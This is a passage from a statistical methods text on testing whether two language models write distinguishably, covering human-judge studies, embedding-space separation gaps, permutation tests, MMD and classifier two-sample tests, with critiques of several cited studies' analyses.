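Feedback is useful during practice but makes results harder to interpret if it continues during the test. Among the Czech speakers who received it, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, so their average mixes answers they gave as novices with answers they gave after learning from feedback. In the running example, judges get feedback only during practice. Neither Russell and colleagues nor Golub and colleagues gave their judges any.

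Judges also get tired. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to rate news fragments on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly called everything fake. These figures need some caution because the paper reports 1,054 participants who each rated at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 ratings, but only 2,318 ratings in total.

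Two other studies found no decline, though neither could have shown much of one. Golub's judges classified 40 problems each and the order made no difference, but they were close to guessing throughout, so their accuracy had little room to fall. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) found no change between early and late answers, but its judges averaged only eight comparisons each. Thirty items seems a sensible working limit, though not an established one. The running example has 20 practice pairs and 20 test pairs, so the tester holds the practice and the test on different days.

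Some judges will barely read the texts. Milička and colleagues added three pairs, each followed by an easy question about the topic, and excluded the 33 of 291 people who got one wrong. Golub and colleagues paid 50 cents for each correct answer. Tabach recorded reading times, and the fastest quarter of responses, all under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly. The tester can also set a minimum reading time, which should be fixed in advance with the other exclusion rules.

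### How well people do

There is little direct evidence on whether people can tell one model from another. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that distinguished five chatbots with 97.1% accuracy. When the researchers tried to distinguish two models themselves, they reached only 60% to 70% accuracy, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. If their result is typical, human judges miss much of the difference between models.

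The university's article doesn't give the procedure or the number of texts. The precision of the accuracy figure depends heavily on that number. If the researchers got 13 right out of 20, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. With 130 out of 200, the range would be 58% to 71%.

In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 people compared real online discussions with simulated ones and picked the real one 61% of the time. They did worse when Llama 3 had written the simulation than when GPT-4o had, so the two models' texts must have differed in some way that affected readers. This evidence is indirect because nobody asked the readers which model was which.

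Loth and colleagues compared six models and found no significant difference in how human their texts seemed (p = 0.09). Readers might still have been able to tell the models apart, because a terse model and a chatty one could seem equally human on average.

The other studies test different distinctions, mostly between human and AI text, and their results vary widely. Russell's five experienced users judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Expert annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) averaged 87.6% over about 9,000 examples. Golub's 67 judges, all students who had taken game theory, averaged 50.9%. The studies also used different texts and models, so the judges' experience can't account for the whole gap.

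A majority vote also makes a group look better than its members. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote will be right 68% of the time. One of Russell's five judges caught only 59.3% of the AI articles overall, and 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, because they took informal touches as a sign of a human author. The majority vote almost completely hid this judge's errors, but voting won't correct errors that come from a misconception the judges share.

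Golub's problems did differ by source, even though the judges could hardly tell. A simple statistical model using nine features, such as word counts and the number of equations, identified the source of 67% to 70% of problems it hadn't seen. The most consistent clue was the ratio of solution length to problem length, which was higher for problems by professors. Unlike the model, the judges mostly erred by taking AI problems for human ones, so they were probably looking at different features altogether.

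Tabach's study compared writers who had been warned that an AI detector would check their work with writers who hadn't. The 21 writers had access to the same chatbot and produced 41 short opinion pieces. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54.13% of the time. Readers may therefore react to fairly subtle differences, but the result doesn't show whether they can recognise a particular model.

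### Scoring the running example

The judges in the running example correctly picked A's text in 104 of 200 constraining pairs (52%) and 132 of 200 open pairs (66%). If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval (the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result) would be about 45% to 59% for the constraining pairs and 59% to 72% for the open ones. So the judges could tell A from B on open prompts, but they may have been guessing on constraining ones.

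The hypothesis was that the models are easier to tell apart on open prompts, so we need to test the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of prompt. It isn't enough that one interval includes 50% and the other doesn't. If judges had given 112 correct answers on one kind of prompt and 116 on the other, only the second result would be significant, even though the two are practically the same. In this case the difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 24, which supports the hypothesis.

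The tester should also ask how likely the study was to detect a small difference on the constraining prompts. The number of independent judgments needed for 80% power, if the true accuracy is p, is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 judgments. For p = 0.55, the same calculation gives about 783. Halving the distance from chance roughly quadruples the required sample, so 200 pairs are barely enough to detect an accuracy of 60% and far too few for 55%.

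### Allowing for repeated judges and texts

Those figures assume that each judgment tells the tester something new. In fact each judge contributes ten judgments of each kind, and a judge who has learned A's style will tend to get all ten right. The effective number of judgments is therefore smaller than 200:

effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of judgments per judge, and ρ (the *intraclass correlation*) measures how much more alike two answers from the same judge are than two answers from different judges. A ρ of 0.05 means that the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and a ρ of 0.1 means about 16.

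| ρ | Effective number out of 200 | 95% interval, open pairs | 95% interval, constraining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 59–72% | 45–59% |
| 0.05 | 138 | 58–73% | 44–60% |
| 0.1 | 105 | 57–74% | 43–61% |

The result on open prompts still holds by a wide margin, but the null result is weaker. With an effective sample size of 138 judgments, the test had only about a 65% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60%, and about a 20% chance of detecting one of 55%.

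For a given number of judgments, it is better to have more judges who each see fewer pairs. At ρ = 0.05, a tester who wants the equivalent of 194 independent judgments needs about 280 judgments if each judge sees ten pairs, but about 570 if each judge sees forty.

How much judges vary depends on who they are. Golub's judges had scores with a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points. Guessing on 40 problems would produce 7.9, so they showed hardly any sign of differing in ability. Scores in Russell's group, which mixed experienced users and novices, varied much more.

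Prompts cause the same problem. Each prompt in the running example supplies ten pairs, and if A happens to use a strange opening for one refund email, all ten may be easy. The usual solution is a *mixed-effects logistic regression*, which estimates the variation among judges and among prompts together with the effect of interest:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × (open prompt) + judge effect + prompt effect

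The coefficient b₁ then shows whether open prompts make the models easier to tell apart, after adjusting for differences in judges' skill and prompts' difficulty. With only 20 judges, the estimate of how much judges' skill varies will be rough.

Tabach's analysis shows the risk of skipping this step. He calculated a p-value of 0.000243 by treating all 1,999 comparisons as independent, although they involve only 41 pieces, each of which appeared about 100 times. He acknowledges this and says the mixed model is the better test. Using the mixed model would probably make a big difference here, because the share of judges who took a piece for human ranged from about 30% to 76% across pieces.

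In a rough recalculation that treats each piece as one observation, the gap between the two groups of writers is about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence at best. The evidence would be weaker if each of the 21 writers counted as one observation, since most wrote two pieces. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and excluding that person's work lowers the 54.13% to about 52.1%.

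Golub and colleagues used a good method to account for repeated judges and texts. They kept every judge's answers fixed, shuffled the labels marking which problems were human, and recalculated the accuracy. They repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels matched the answers at least as well as the real ones did. Each shuffle uses the same judges and problems, so a judge's habits or a problem's oddities affect the shuffled results too. Across all 2,680 judgments, the p-value was 0.014. They concluded that judges can detect a difference collectively even though individuals perform at chance.

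The benchmark seems to have a problem, however, because the shuffled accuracies in the pooled test averaged 48.8%. If half of the labels were human, shuffled labels would match any set of answers 50% of the time on average. The difference is probably because the pool combined three versions of the experiment. It held 450 texts, counting problems with and without solutions separately, and apparently only 180 of them (40%) were human. The judges answered "human" about 56% of the time, and shuffled labels that are 40% human would match those answers 48.8% of the time on average (0.4 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.44), the same average that Golub and colleagues report.

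But each judge drew problems from an evenly balanced set, so the right chance baseline for the observed 50.9% is 50%, which it exceeds by less than one standard error. None of the three versions of the experiment gives a significant result on its own either (p = 0.105, 0.404 and 0.488). The evidence that the two kinds of problem differ therefore comes mainly from the statistical model with nine features, and the judges' results add little to it.

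### When "no difference" is a fair conclusion

The 52% on constraining prompts is a null result. To claim there is no meaningful difference there, the tester needs to state how large a difference would matter and then run an *equivalence test*.

Suppose the tester decides in advance that an accuracy between 40% and 60% is too close to guessing to matter. The range extends below 50% because judges who are consistently wrong can also tell the texts apart. The tester then checks whether the data rule out both an accuracy above 60% and one below 40%, each at the 5% level. They do if the 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies entirely within the range.

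For 104 correct answers out of 200, the 90% interval is about 46% to 58% if the judgments are independent, so the result passes. With ρ = 0.05, the interval is 45% to 59%, which still passes. With ρ = 0.1, its upper end is almost exactly 60%, so a fraction of a percentage point decides whether the result passes. With a margin of 45% to 55%, the result would fail in all three cases.

The right margin depends on how the result will be used. Judges who are 60% accurate on pairs are wrong two times in five, which makes them no use for identifying who wrote a particular email. That accuracy could still matter to someone estimating how many of ten thousand emails came from A. The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the scores, because almost any null result will pass if the margin is wide enough.

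Narrower margins require many more judgments. If judges are guessing, a margin of 10 points either way takes about 214 independent judgments for 80% power, and a margin of 5 points takes about 857. With ten pairs per judge and ρ = 0.05, the 5-point margin would need roughly 125 judges.

Loth and colleagues base their conclusion that people "cannot reliably tell" human-written from machine-written news on a nonsignificant difference (p = 0.38). They stated no equivalence margin, and about 98% of their texts were machine-written. If the ratings were spread evenly over the texts, fewer than 50 of the 2,318 were of human-written texts. With so few, the study had 80% power only for differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a real but modest ability to tell the two apart.

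## Measuring separation in embedding space

The judges scored only 52% on the constraining prompts, but people miss patterns that a computer can measure using embeddings. If A and B answer a prompt differently, the embeddings of their answers should form two separate clusters, and the tester can measure the distance between them. The result depends a lot on the encoder, though, because embeddings reflect some differences between texts much more strongly than others.

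### Distances within and between models

The tester starts by choosing an encoder, preferably one unrelated to A and B, since an encoder built from A's family might represent A's habits more finely than B's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which compares models' answers in 13 languages, used one encoder that shares lineage with a model family in the study and another that shares lineage with none. The encoder turns each of the 800 texts into an embedding. The tester rescales every embedding to length 1, which leaves the cosine distances unchanged, and calculates three averages for each prompt:

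- D_AA, the mean cosine distance between two different answers by A (45 pairs)
- D_BB, the mean distance between two different answers by B (45 pairs)
- D_AB, the mean distance between an answer by A and an answer by B (100 pairs)

Finally, the tester averages each of these over the 20 prompts of each kind. In the running example, the results are:

| | D_AA | D_BB | D_AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraining prompts | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.115 |
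| Open prompts | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

D_AA and D_BB measure *dispersion*, or how widely each model's answers spread out. Both models have low dispersion on the constraining prompts, but that doesn't show whether they agree. Suppose all of A's refund refusals have embeddings close to (1, 0). If B's are also close to (1, 0), the two clouds coincide. If B's are all close to (0.8, 0.6), the clouds lie 0.2 apart, and anyone with access to the embeddings could tell them apart. Each model's dispersion is near zero in both cases. In Kelley's terms, dispersion measures consistency, but the tester also needs to measure consensus.

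D_AB isn't enough by itself either. A distance of 0.50 between the models' open answers would mean very little if two answers by A were also 0.50 apart.

### The separation gap

The *separation gap* compares the distance between the models with the average distance within them:

gap = D_AB − (D_AA + D_BB) / 2

This gives 0.115 − 0.11 = 0.005 for the constraining prompts and 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08 for the open ones. The formula averages both dispersions because using only one can mislead. On the constraining prompts, B's answers are further from each other (0.12) than from A's (0.115) because B varies more than A.

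For embeddings of length 1, the gap has a simple geometric meaning. The cosine distance between two such embeddings a and b is 1 − a·b, where a·b is the sum of the products of their numbers. If μ_A and μ_B are the mean embeddings of all the answers that A and B could give to a prompt, then on average

D_AB = 1 − μ_A·μ_B

D_AA = 1 − ‖μ_A‖²

D_BB = 1 − ‖μ_B‖²

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. Substituting these into the formula for the gap gives

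gap = ½‖μ_A‖² + ½‖μ_B‖² − μ_A·μ_B = ½‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

The gap is half the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds. A gap of 0.08 means the centres are 0.4 apart, and a gap of 0.005 means they are 0.1 apart.

Estimating the gap from a sample of texts only works if the tester leaves out self-pairs, the comparisons of each text with itself. Self-pairs always have a distance of 0, so including them makes the dispersion look smaller and the gap larger. With ten answers per model, the open gap would rise from 0.08 to 0.122 and the constraining gap from 0.005 to 0.016. Even if A and B were the same model, the tester would find a gap of about 0.04 on the open prompts and 0.01 on the constraining ones, which would seem to confirm the hypothesis that models differ more on open prompts. Without self-pairs, the expected gap between identical models is zero, though a particular sample can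 give a slightly negative one.

The gap misses any difference that leaves the means equal. Suppose A's answers are split evenly between formal replies, with embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), and chatty ones, with embedding (0.6, −0.8, 0). B's are split evenly between stories, at (0.6, 0, 0.8), and lists, at (0.6, 0, −0.8). The models never give the same answer, but both means are (0.6, 0, 0), so the gap is zero.

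### Testing the gap against chance

Ten answers from each model will rarely have exactly the same mean, even if the models are identical. *PTED* (2026), which describes a closely related test for scientific data, explains that a distance between two samples "lacks a reference scale" and that shuffling the samples can provide one. This is a *permutation test*, the method that Golub and colleagues applied to their judges' answers:

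1. For each prompt, pool the ten answers by A and the ten by B.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that a random ten of the twenty count as A's.
3. Recalculate the gap for every prompt and average over the prompts.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If A and B answer each prompt in the same way, the labels are arbitrary and shuffling them makes no meaningful difference. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) explains that this holds for any quantity the tester calculates from the pooled texts, so the test makes no assumptions about the shape of the embedding clouds.

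The tester should shuffle the labels only among answers to the same prompt. Shuffling them across all 400 texts might give one group fourteen answers to the refund prompt and the other six. Differences in topic would then produce large gaps between the shuffled groups' overall means, and these gaps could hide a real difference between the models.

The permutation test shuffles texts rather than pairs because pairs that share a text are not independent. Twenty texts produce 190 pairs, and each text appears in 19 of them, so one odd answer shifts 19 distances. With 20 texts for each of 20 prompts, an ordinary significance test on the pairs would treat 3,800 pairs as independent observations when there are only 400 texts. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of AI fiction, embeds individual sentences and warns that sentences from the same story are not independent either. A tester who embeds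 sentences should therefore shuffle whole stories.

In the running example, the open gap of 0.08 is far larger than shuffling would produce. The result for the constraining prompts depends on how varied the answers are. By a rough calculation, if the answers to each prompt vary in about ten independent directions, the shuffled averages will have a standard deviation of about 0.001, and a gap of 0.005 will be clearly significant. If the answers mostly switch between two stock phrasings, the standard deviation will be about 0.0035, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

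To test whether A and B are further apart on open prompts in general, the tester should treat the 40 per-prompt gaps as the data and shuffle the labels "open" and "constraining" among them.

A significant gap can also be trivially small, since with enough texts almost any difference will be significant. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) deals with this by widening the null hypothesis to allow for rewordings of the prompt that don't change its meaning. The running example allows a simpler version of this check, because the tester reworded five prompts of each kind. If the gap between A's answers to the original and reworded refund prompts is 0.005, swapping A for B matters no more than changing a few words of the prompt.

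Plots are a poor substitute for any of these tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a well-known two-dimensional plot in which models' metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters. In their own data, such plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, and a clustering method that used many more dimensions found at least 22 clusters for every topic. A plot can also make separate groups look merged, because the direction that separates them may not be one of the two plotted.

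### Unequal spread

Ecologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of sites by the species that live there, and many of them use *PERMANOVA* (permutational multivariate analysis of variance). This also shuffles labels, but its test statistic, pseudo-F, divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. With n answers from each model to one prompt, and the ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1, it works out as

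F = 1 + n × gap / W

where W is the average of D_AA and D_BB. A prompt with the average open values has F = 1 + 10 × 0.08 / 0.42 = 2.9, and one with the average constraining values has F = 1 + 10 × 0.005 / 0.11 = 1.45. The gap on open prompts is 16 times as large as on constraining ones, but only about four times as large relative to the spread of the answers. Both comparisons are legitimate, and the tester should say in advance which one the hypothesis concerns.

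A significant PERMANOVA result can mean that the groups differ in location (their centres), in dispersion or in both, as PRIMER-e's *Rationale*, from a manual for ecologists' statistical software, explains. The separation gap has the same ambiguity. Suppose B runs at a higher temperature, so that its answers point in the same average direction as A's but spread more widely, with a dispersion of 0.51 against A's 0.19. B's mean then has a length of 0.7 and A's has a length of 0.9, so the gap is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, even though neither model leans towards any content or style that the other avoids.

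This hardly matters in the running example, where the models' dispersions on open prompts, 0.40 and 0.44, would by themselves produce a gap of less than 0.001. When the dispersions differ more, the tester can also run *PERMDISP*, which tests only for unequal dispersion. If PERMANOVA is significant and PERMDISP isn't, the groups probably differ in location. If both are significant, a difference in location remains uncertain, according to PRIMER-e's *Concluding remarks*.

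The danger also depends on the sample sizes. Anderson and Walsh (2012), in *How does heterogeneity of multivariate dispersions affect ANOSIM, PERMANOVA, and the Mantel test?*, simulated groups with unequal spread and found that the difference in spread didn't easily distort PERMANOVA's results, especially when the groups were the same size. Two older tests, ANOSIM and the Mantel test, were far more sensitive. When the groups differed in size, the effect depended on whether the larger group had the wider spread. The tester therefore has another reason to be careful with exclusions, because discarding three of A's ten answers as refusals would leave groups of seven and ten.

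### Maximum mean discrepancy

The tester can close the loophole of equal means by changing the way of comparing two texts. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is a family of measures that do this. Each uses a *kernel*, a function k that scores how similar two texts are:

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are independent answers by A, and b and b′ are independent answers by B. If the kernel is cosine similarity, MMD² is twice the separation gap, so it is also zero when the two models have the same mean embedding. But some kernels are *characteristic*, which, as Wang and colleagues explain, means that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. One common choice is the Gaussian kernel, whose simplest form is e^(−d²), where d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. For the models that never give the same answer but have the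 same mean, the Gaussian kernel gives an MMD² of 0.52 instead of 0.

An even simpler fix is to replace each cosine distance c with √(2c), which is the straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1, and leave the rest of the procedure alone. The gap then becomes half the *energy distance*, which can also detect any difference if the sample is large enough. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2013) proved that energy distances are a kind of MMD. In small samples, though, a kernel that can detect any difference given enough data may be worse at detecting the differences that actually occur.

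Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) faced this trade-off in *Model Equality Testing*. Like Wang and colleagues, they wanted users to be able to check which model a company is running. The user collects answers from the company's service and from a trusted copy of the published model, then tests whether both sets come from the same distribution. One candidate kernel gave 1 if two answers were identical and 0 otherwise. In principle it can detect any difference between the distributions, but a small sample may contain no identical answers.

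A cruder kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, worked better. It can't detect every difference, because two models might use each token equally often at each position but combine them differently. Gao and colleagues tested it on altered versions of five models, some compressed and some with a hidden watermark in their word choice. They used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia by up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting the mildest compression, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32.

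Telling different models apart was easier. When the test compared characters instead of tokens across 13 models, it detected every swap with 100% power except those between members of the Llama family. For example, its power was 75% for swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

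The running example has a similar number of prompts and samples, so an equality test of this kind would probably distinguish A from B even on some of the constraining prompts. But rejecting equality shows only that the two sources differ in some way, which is a much weaker claim than that A has recognisable habits of its own. Compression and watermarks change a model's output without giving it a new way of writing, and Wang and colleagues found that even a stray space in the system message can make a text-based test flag an unchanged model.

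### Removing the topic

Model identity should persist across prompts, so the tester also needs to know whether A differs from B in the same way on each prompt. Raw embeddings are nearly useless for this because they reflect topic much more than style. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to unrelated prompts and found a median cosine similarity of 0.111 when one model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did.

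*Prompt-centring* removes the part of the embedding that all the answers to a prompt share:

centred embedding = x(m, p, i) − x̄(p)

Here x(m, p, i) is the embedding of model m's i-th answer to prompt p, and x̄(p) is the mean embedding of all models' answers to that prompt, with each model weighted equally.

Suppose A's mean embedding is (0.9, 0.3) on the first prompt and (0.2, 0.8) on the second, while B's is (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). The prompts are far apart, but after centring, A's mean is (0, 0.1) on both, so A differs from the average in the same direction each time. If A and B swapped places on the second prompt, A's centred means would be (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), which average to zero. The separation gap is 0.02 on each prompt in both cases, so only the centred embeddings show whether the difference is consistent. How much centring helps in practice depends on how strongly the prompts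 dominate the embeddings.

Centring moves both sets of embeddings by the same amount, so it doesn't change a gap calculated from the distance between their means. But the centred embeddings no longer have length 1, so the cosine distances between them change and the original formula no longer applies.

Centring can't show which of two models is unusual, because their centred means are always exact opposites. Including more models makes the average a better reference point. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) maps many models by measuring the distances between their average answers to the same questions. Centring always removes whatever all the models have in common, including habits from shared training.

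Topic also distorts attempts to put distances on a common scale. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers per prompt from each of 18 models, on 279 open-ended prompts. The mean distance was 0.101 within models and 0.176 between them, a gap of 0.075. They also measured random pairs from across all models and prompts, which were 0.895 apart, and used them as the far end of a scale:

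N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within) = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) ≈ 0.905

Answers from different models are 74% further apart than answers from the same model, and with 30 answers per prompt a permutation test would very likely find the models distinct. N is still 0.905, close to the value of 1 that would mean different models are no further apart than one model's own answers. It is this high mostly because the random pairs nearly always differ in topic.

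Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a stricter comparison, using answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs of these answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, or a distance of roughly 0.3. Two answers can therefore be close in embedding space merely because they respond to the same prompt, even if they express different ideas.

### Length and the choice of encoder

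Length is another possible cause of separation. If A writes 300 words where B writes 100, the embeddings may differ because A covers more ground. The evidence so far suggests that this is often a smaller problem than it sounds. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded prompts in ways that changed the median length of the answers to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original, and the wording that increased diversity most produced the shortest answers. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but the main result held after the researchers capped the length and embedded the texts again. In the running example, the tester can easily do the same check by cutting both answers in each pair to the same number of words, and can also repeat the first-sentence check planned for the judges.

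The choice of encoder affects the size of a measured difference more than its direction. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* compared the similarity of two answers by one model with the similarity of two people's answers, across 299 combinations of model and language. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the average similarity was 0.857 for one model's answers and 0.657 for two people's. With a second encoder, the models' answers were also more alike in 285 of the 299 combinations. A measure that only counts overlapping runs of four characters gave the same direction as the first encoder in 97.7% of cases, but the sizes of the differences had a correlation of only 0.71. So a difference of 0.08 with one encoder isn't comparable to a difference of 0.08 with another, and a ranking of models by these differences may change with the encoder. The tester should name one encoder as the main one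 in advance and report results from at least one other.

### Content or form

An embedding combines a text's meaning and form, so a gap between two embeddings doesn't show which of these differs. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings and a nonsignificant correlation of 0.140 with the form ratings.

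The first figure is weaker evidence against the encoder than it seems, because the raters themselves disagreed about meaning, with a correlation of only 0.445 between two raters. They agreed much better on form (0.688), so the poor result there is due to the encoder. Whether both answers used lists was the best predictor of the form ratings (0.590), but its correlation with embedding similarity was only 0.139. For length, the correlation with embedding similarity was 0.075. Two explanations of a term from graph theory had an embedding similarity of 0.852, yet the raters gave the pair 1 out of 5 for form and 3 out of 5 for meaning. One of the explanations gave a definition that contradicted its own example.

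Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same encoder, raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606. Counting features directly is probably a better way to measure form. *Creative Priming* (2026) does this because a change in either style or content can move an embedding. In Qiu and colleagues' data, answers from different models differed in their stock openings nearly five times as much as answers from the same model, but their embeddings differed only 1.7 times as much. A tester who relied on embeddings alone would miss much of what makes those models recognisable.

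With very short answers, however, embedding distance may mostly reflect the answers' form. In *Trust, but Verify*, Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) wanted to catch operators in a shared computing network who run a different model from the one they promise. They asked three open models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and measured the distance between the models' mean embeddings for each question. The largest distance, 0.529, was between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, on who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

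Few prompts constrain content more than this one. Both models probably named Shakespeare, in which case the distance came from form. One may have given only the name and the other a full sentence with a date. In an answer that short, a few extra words make up most of the text. The embedding can't confirm this, because a wrong name could also produce a large distance. The tester can check by reading the answers, reducing each to the name it gives, and measuring again. If the gap disappears, the models differed only in form. A prompt can evidently constrain content while leaving form open, so the tester should grade the two separately.

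The study also shows why the permutation test matters. Yuan and colleagues report that the average distances between models were 32 to 65 times the scatter within a model, but they compare a distance summed over all 1,536 numbers in an embedding with a scatter averaged per number. Summed the same way, the highest scatter they report, 0.0062, becomes 0.0062 × √1,536 ≈ 0.24. The distance between Llama and either Gemma model was about 0.31, only 1.3 times that scatter.

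Their rule for declaring two sources different has the same flaw. It requires a distance of more than three times the sum of the two scatters, or 0.037 if both are 0.0062. But two batches of 25 answers from a single model with that scatter would typically have means about 0.07 apart (0.24 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.07), so applying the rule would usually lead to the false conclusion that the batches came from different sources.

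Llama and Gemma almost certainly differ, because 0.31 is well above that noise. The result of the second experiment is more doubtful. In it, one Gemma model received two sets of background documents, Wikipedia's pages on Paris and on London, so only the situation changed. The average distance was 0.086, but the reported scatter of 0.0072 would produce a distance of about 0.08 by chance alone.

### Measured and felt similarity

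Even a better measure may not match what people mean when they complain that all models sound the same. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, tried to quantify that impression for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. He asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 dates in world history, and collected about 300 lists with more than 70,000 events. Comparing dates let him avoid relying on how the models worded each event. "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare" and "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima" share little text but refer to the same event.

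Two lists by ChatGPT shared 18 events out of 100 on average, while a list by ChatGPT and one by Gemini shared 14. These figures correspond to D_AA and D_AB, but measure overlap instead of distance. Calculating the separation gap also requires the overlap between two lists by Gemini. If that were 18, the gap would be only 4 events in 100, and if it were 10, there would be no gap.

Kayser-Bril was most struck by what the lists left out, and he compared the exercise to "building a colorimeter calibrated solely on shades of gray". The lists never mentioned the fall of Angkor, though the fall of Rome appeared hundreds of times. Nearly every list included the destruction of Hiroshima, but none included the destruction of Benin City in 1897. Contraception came up three times in 70,000 events.

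Distances between the models' outputs could not reveal these omissions. If A and B both leave out Angkor, the omission adds nothing to D_AB, and prompt-centring removes any trace of it from the embeddings. To detect it, the tester would need a reference from outside the models, such as lists written by historians from several countries.

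## Checking a null result with classifiers and model judges

The first two tests didn't settle whether A and B differ on the constraining prompts. The judges scored 52%, and the separation gap of 0.005 could reflect a real difference or chance, depending on how much the answers vary. Both tests could have missed a difference. The judges had read only 20 labelled pairs beforehand, and the gap weights every direction in embedding space equally, so a small but reliable habit can get lost among other variation. A trained *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled texts to predict the source of new ones, can focus on the features that separate the two models.

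*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the basic procedure. The tester labels every text with its source, sets some texts aside, trains the classifier on the rest, and measures its accuracy on the texts set aside. Accuracy should stay near chance if both sources write in the same way, so accuracy reliably above chance means the sources differ.

In the running example, the classifier identifies the author of 272 of 400 texts on the constraining prompts (68%) and 376 of 400 on the open ones (94%). Each model wrote half of the texts, so these figures have a simple interpretation. If S is the set of texts that the classifier assigns to A, then

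accuracy = ½ + ½ × [P(a text by A is in S) − P(a text by B is in S)]

An accuracy of 68% means that the classifier attributes A's texts to A 36 percentage points more often than it attributes B's texts to A. A single word could produce this gap. If A used "unfortunately" in 60% of its refusals and B in 24%, a classifier that looked only for that word would be right about 60% of A's texts and 76% of B's, or 68% overall. A person reading a few pairs could easily miss the difference.

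The judges also had an easier task than the classifier, because they compared two texts at a time. By the signal-detection formulas in the section on human judges, the classifier's 68% on single texts corresponds to about 75% on pairs, much better than the judges' 52%.

### Splitting the texts by prompt

The tester has to keep all the answers to one prompt on the same side of the train/test split. Suppose model A opens refund refusals with "Unfortunately" and delivery apologies with "Sorry", while model B does the opposite. If the tester splits the texts at random, both kinds of message will appear in the training set, and the classifier can learn a separate rule for each prompt and score almost 100%. The difference would be real, but it wouldn't be a general habit of either model. A classifier trained only on the refund refusals would get every delivery apology wrong.

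In the crossed design, both models answer every prompt, so the classifier can't identify A by its topics. But it can still succeed with rules that hold for a single prompt, unless the data is split by prompt so that no prompt appears in both the training and test sets.

In the running example, the tester therefore divides the 20 constraining prompts into five groups of four. The classifier trains on the 320 texts from 16 prompts and predicts the 80 texts from the other four. The tester repeats this five times, leaving out a different group and training a new classifier each time, so that every text gets one prediction. The tester does the same with the open prompts. Each reworded prompt, if included, goes in the same group as its original. The tester also has to choose the classifier's settings using only the training prompts, because trying ten settings and reporting the best score on the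 held-out texts would inflate the result.

For a single split, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives accuracy a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/(4n) when the sources are identical, where n is the number of test texts. With 80 texts, the standard deviation is 5.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 59% could be luck. With all 400, the formula gives 2.5 points, but that is too small because answers to the same prompt resemble each other and the five classifiers share most of their training texts.

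A permutation test within each prompt avoids both problems, as long as the tester retrains all five classifiers after every shuffle. The result in the running example would very likely pass, because 68% would be 3.6 standard deviations above chance even if the true standard deviation were 5 points.

### What a failed classifier would show

If the classifier had scored 51% on the constraining prompts, the tester could have concluded only that this type of classifier, with 320 training texts, couldn't separate the models on new prompts. For example, a classifier that only counts words can't tell "We can't refund opened products" from "Opened products we can't refund". A's answers could also differ from B's on every prompt but in a different way each time, so a rule learned from the training prompts wouldn't work on new ones.

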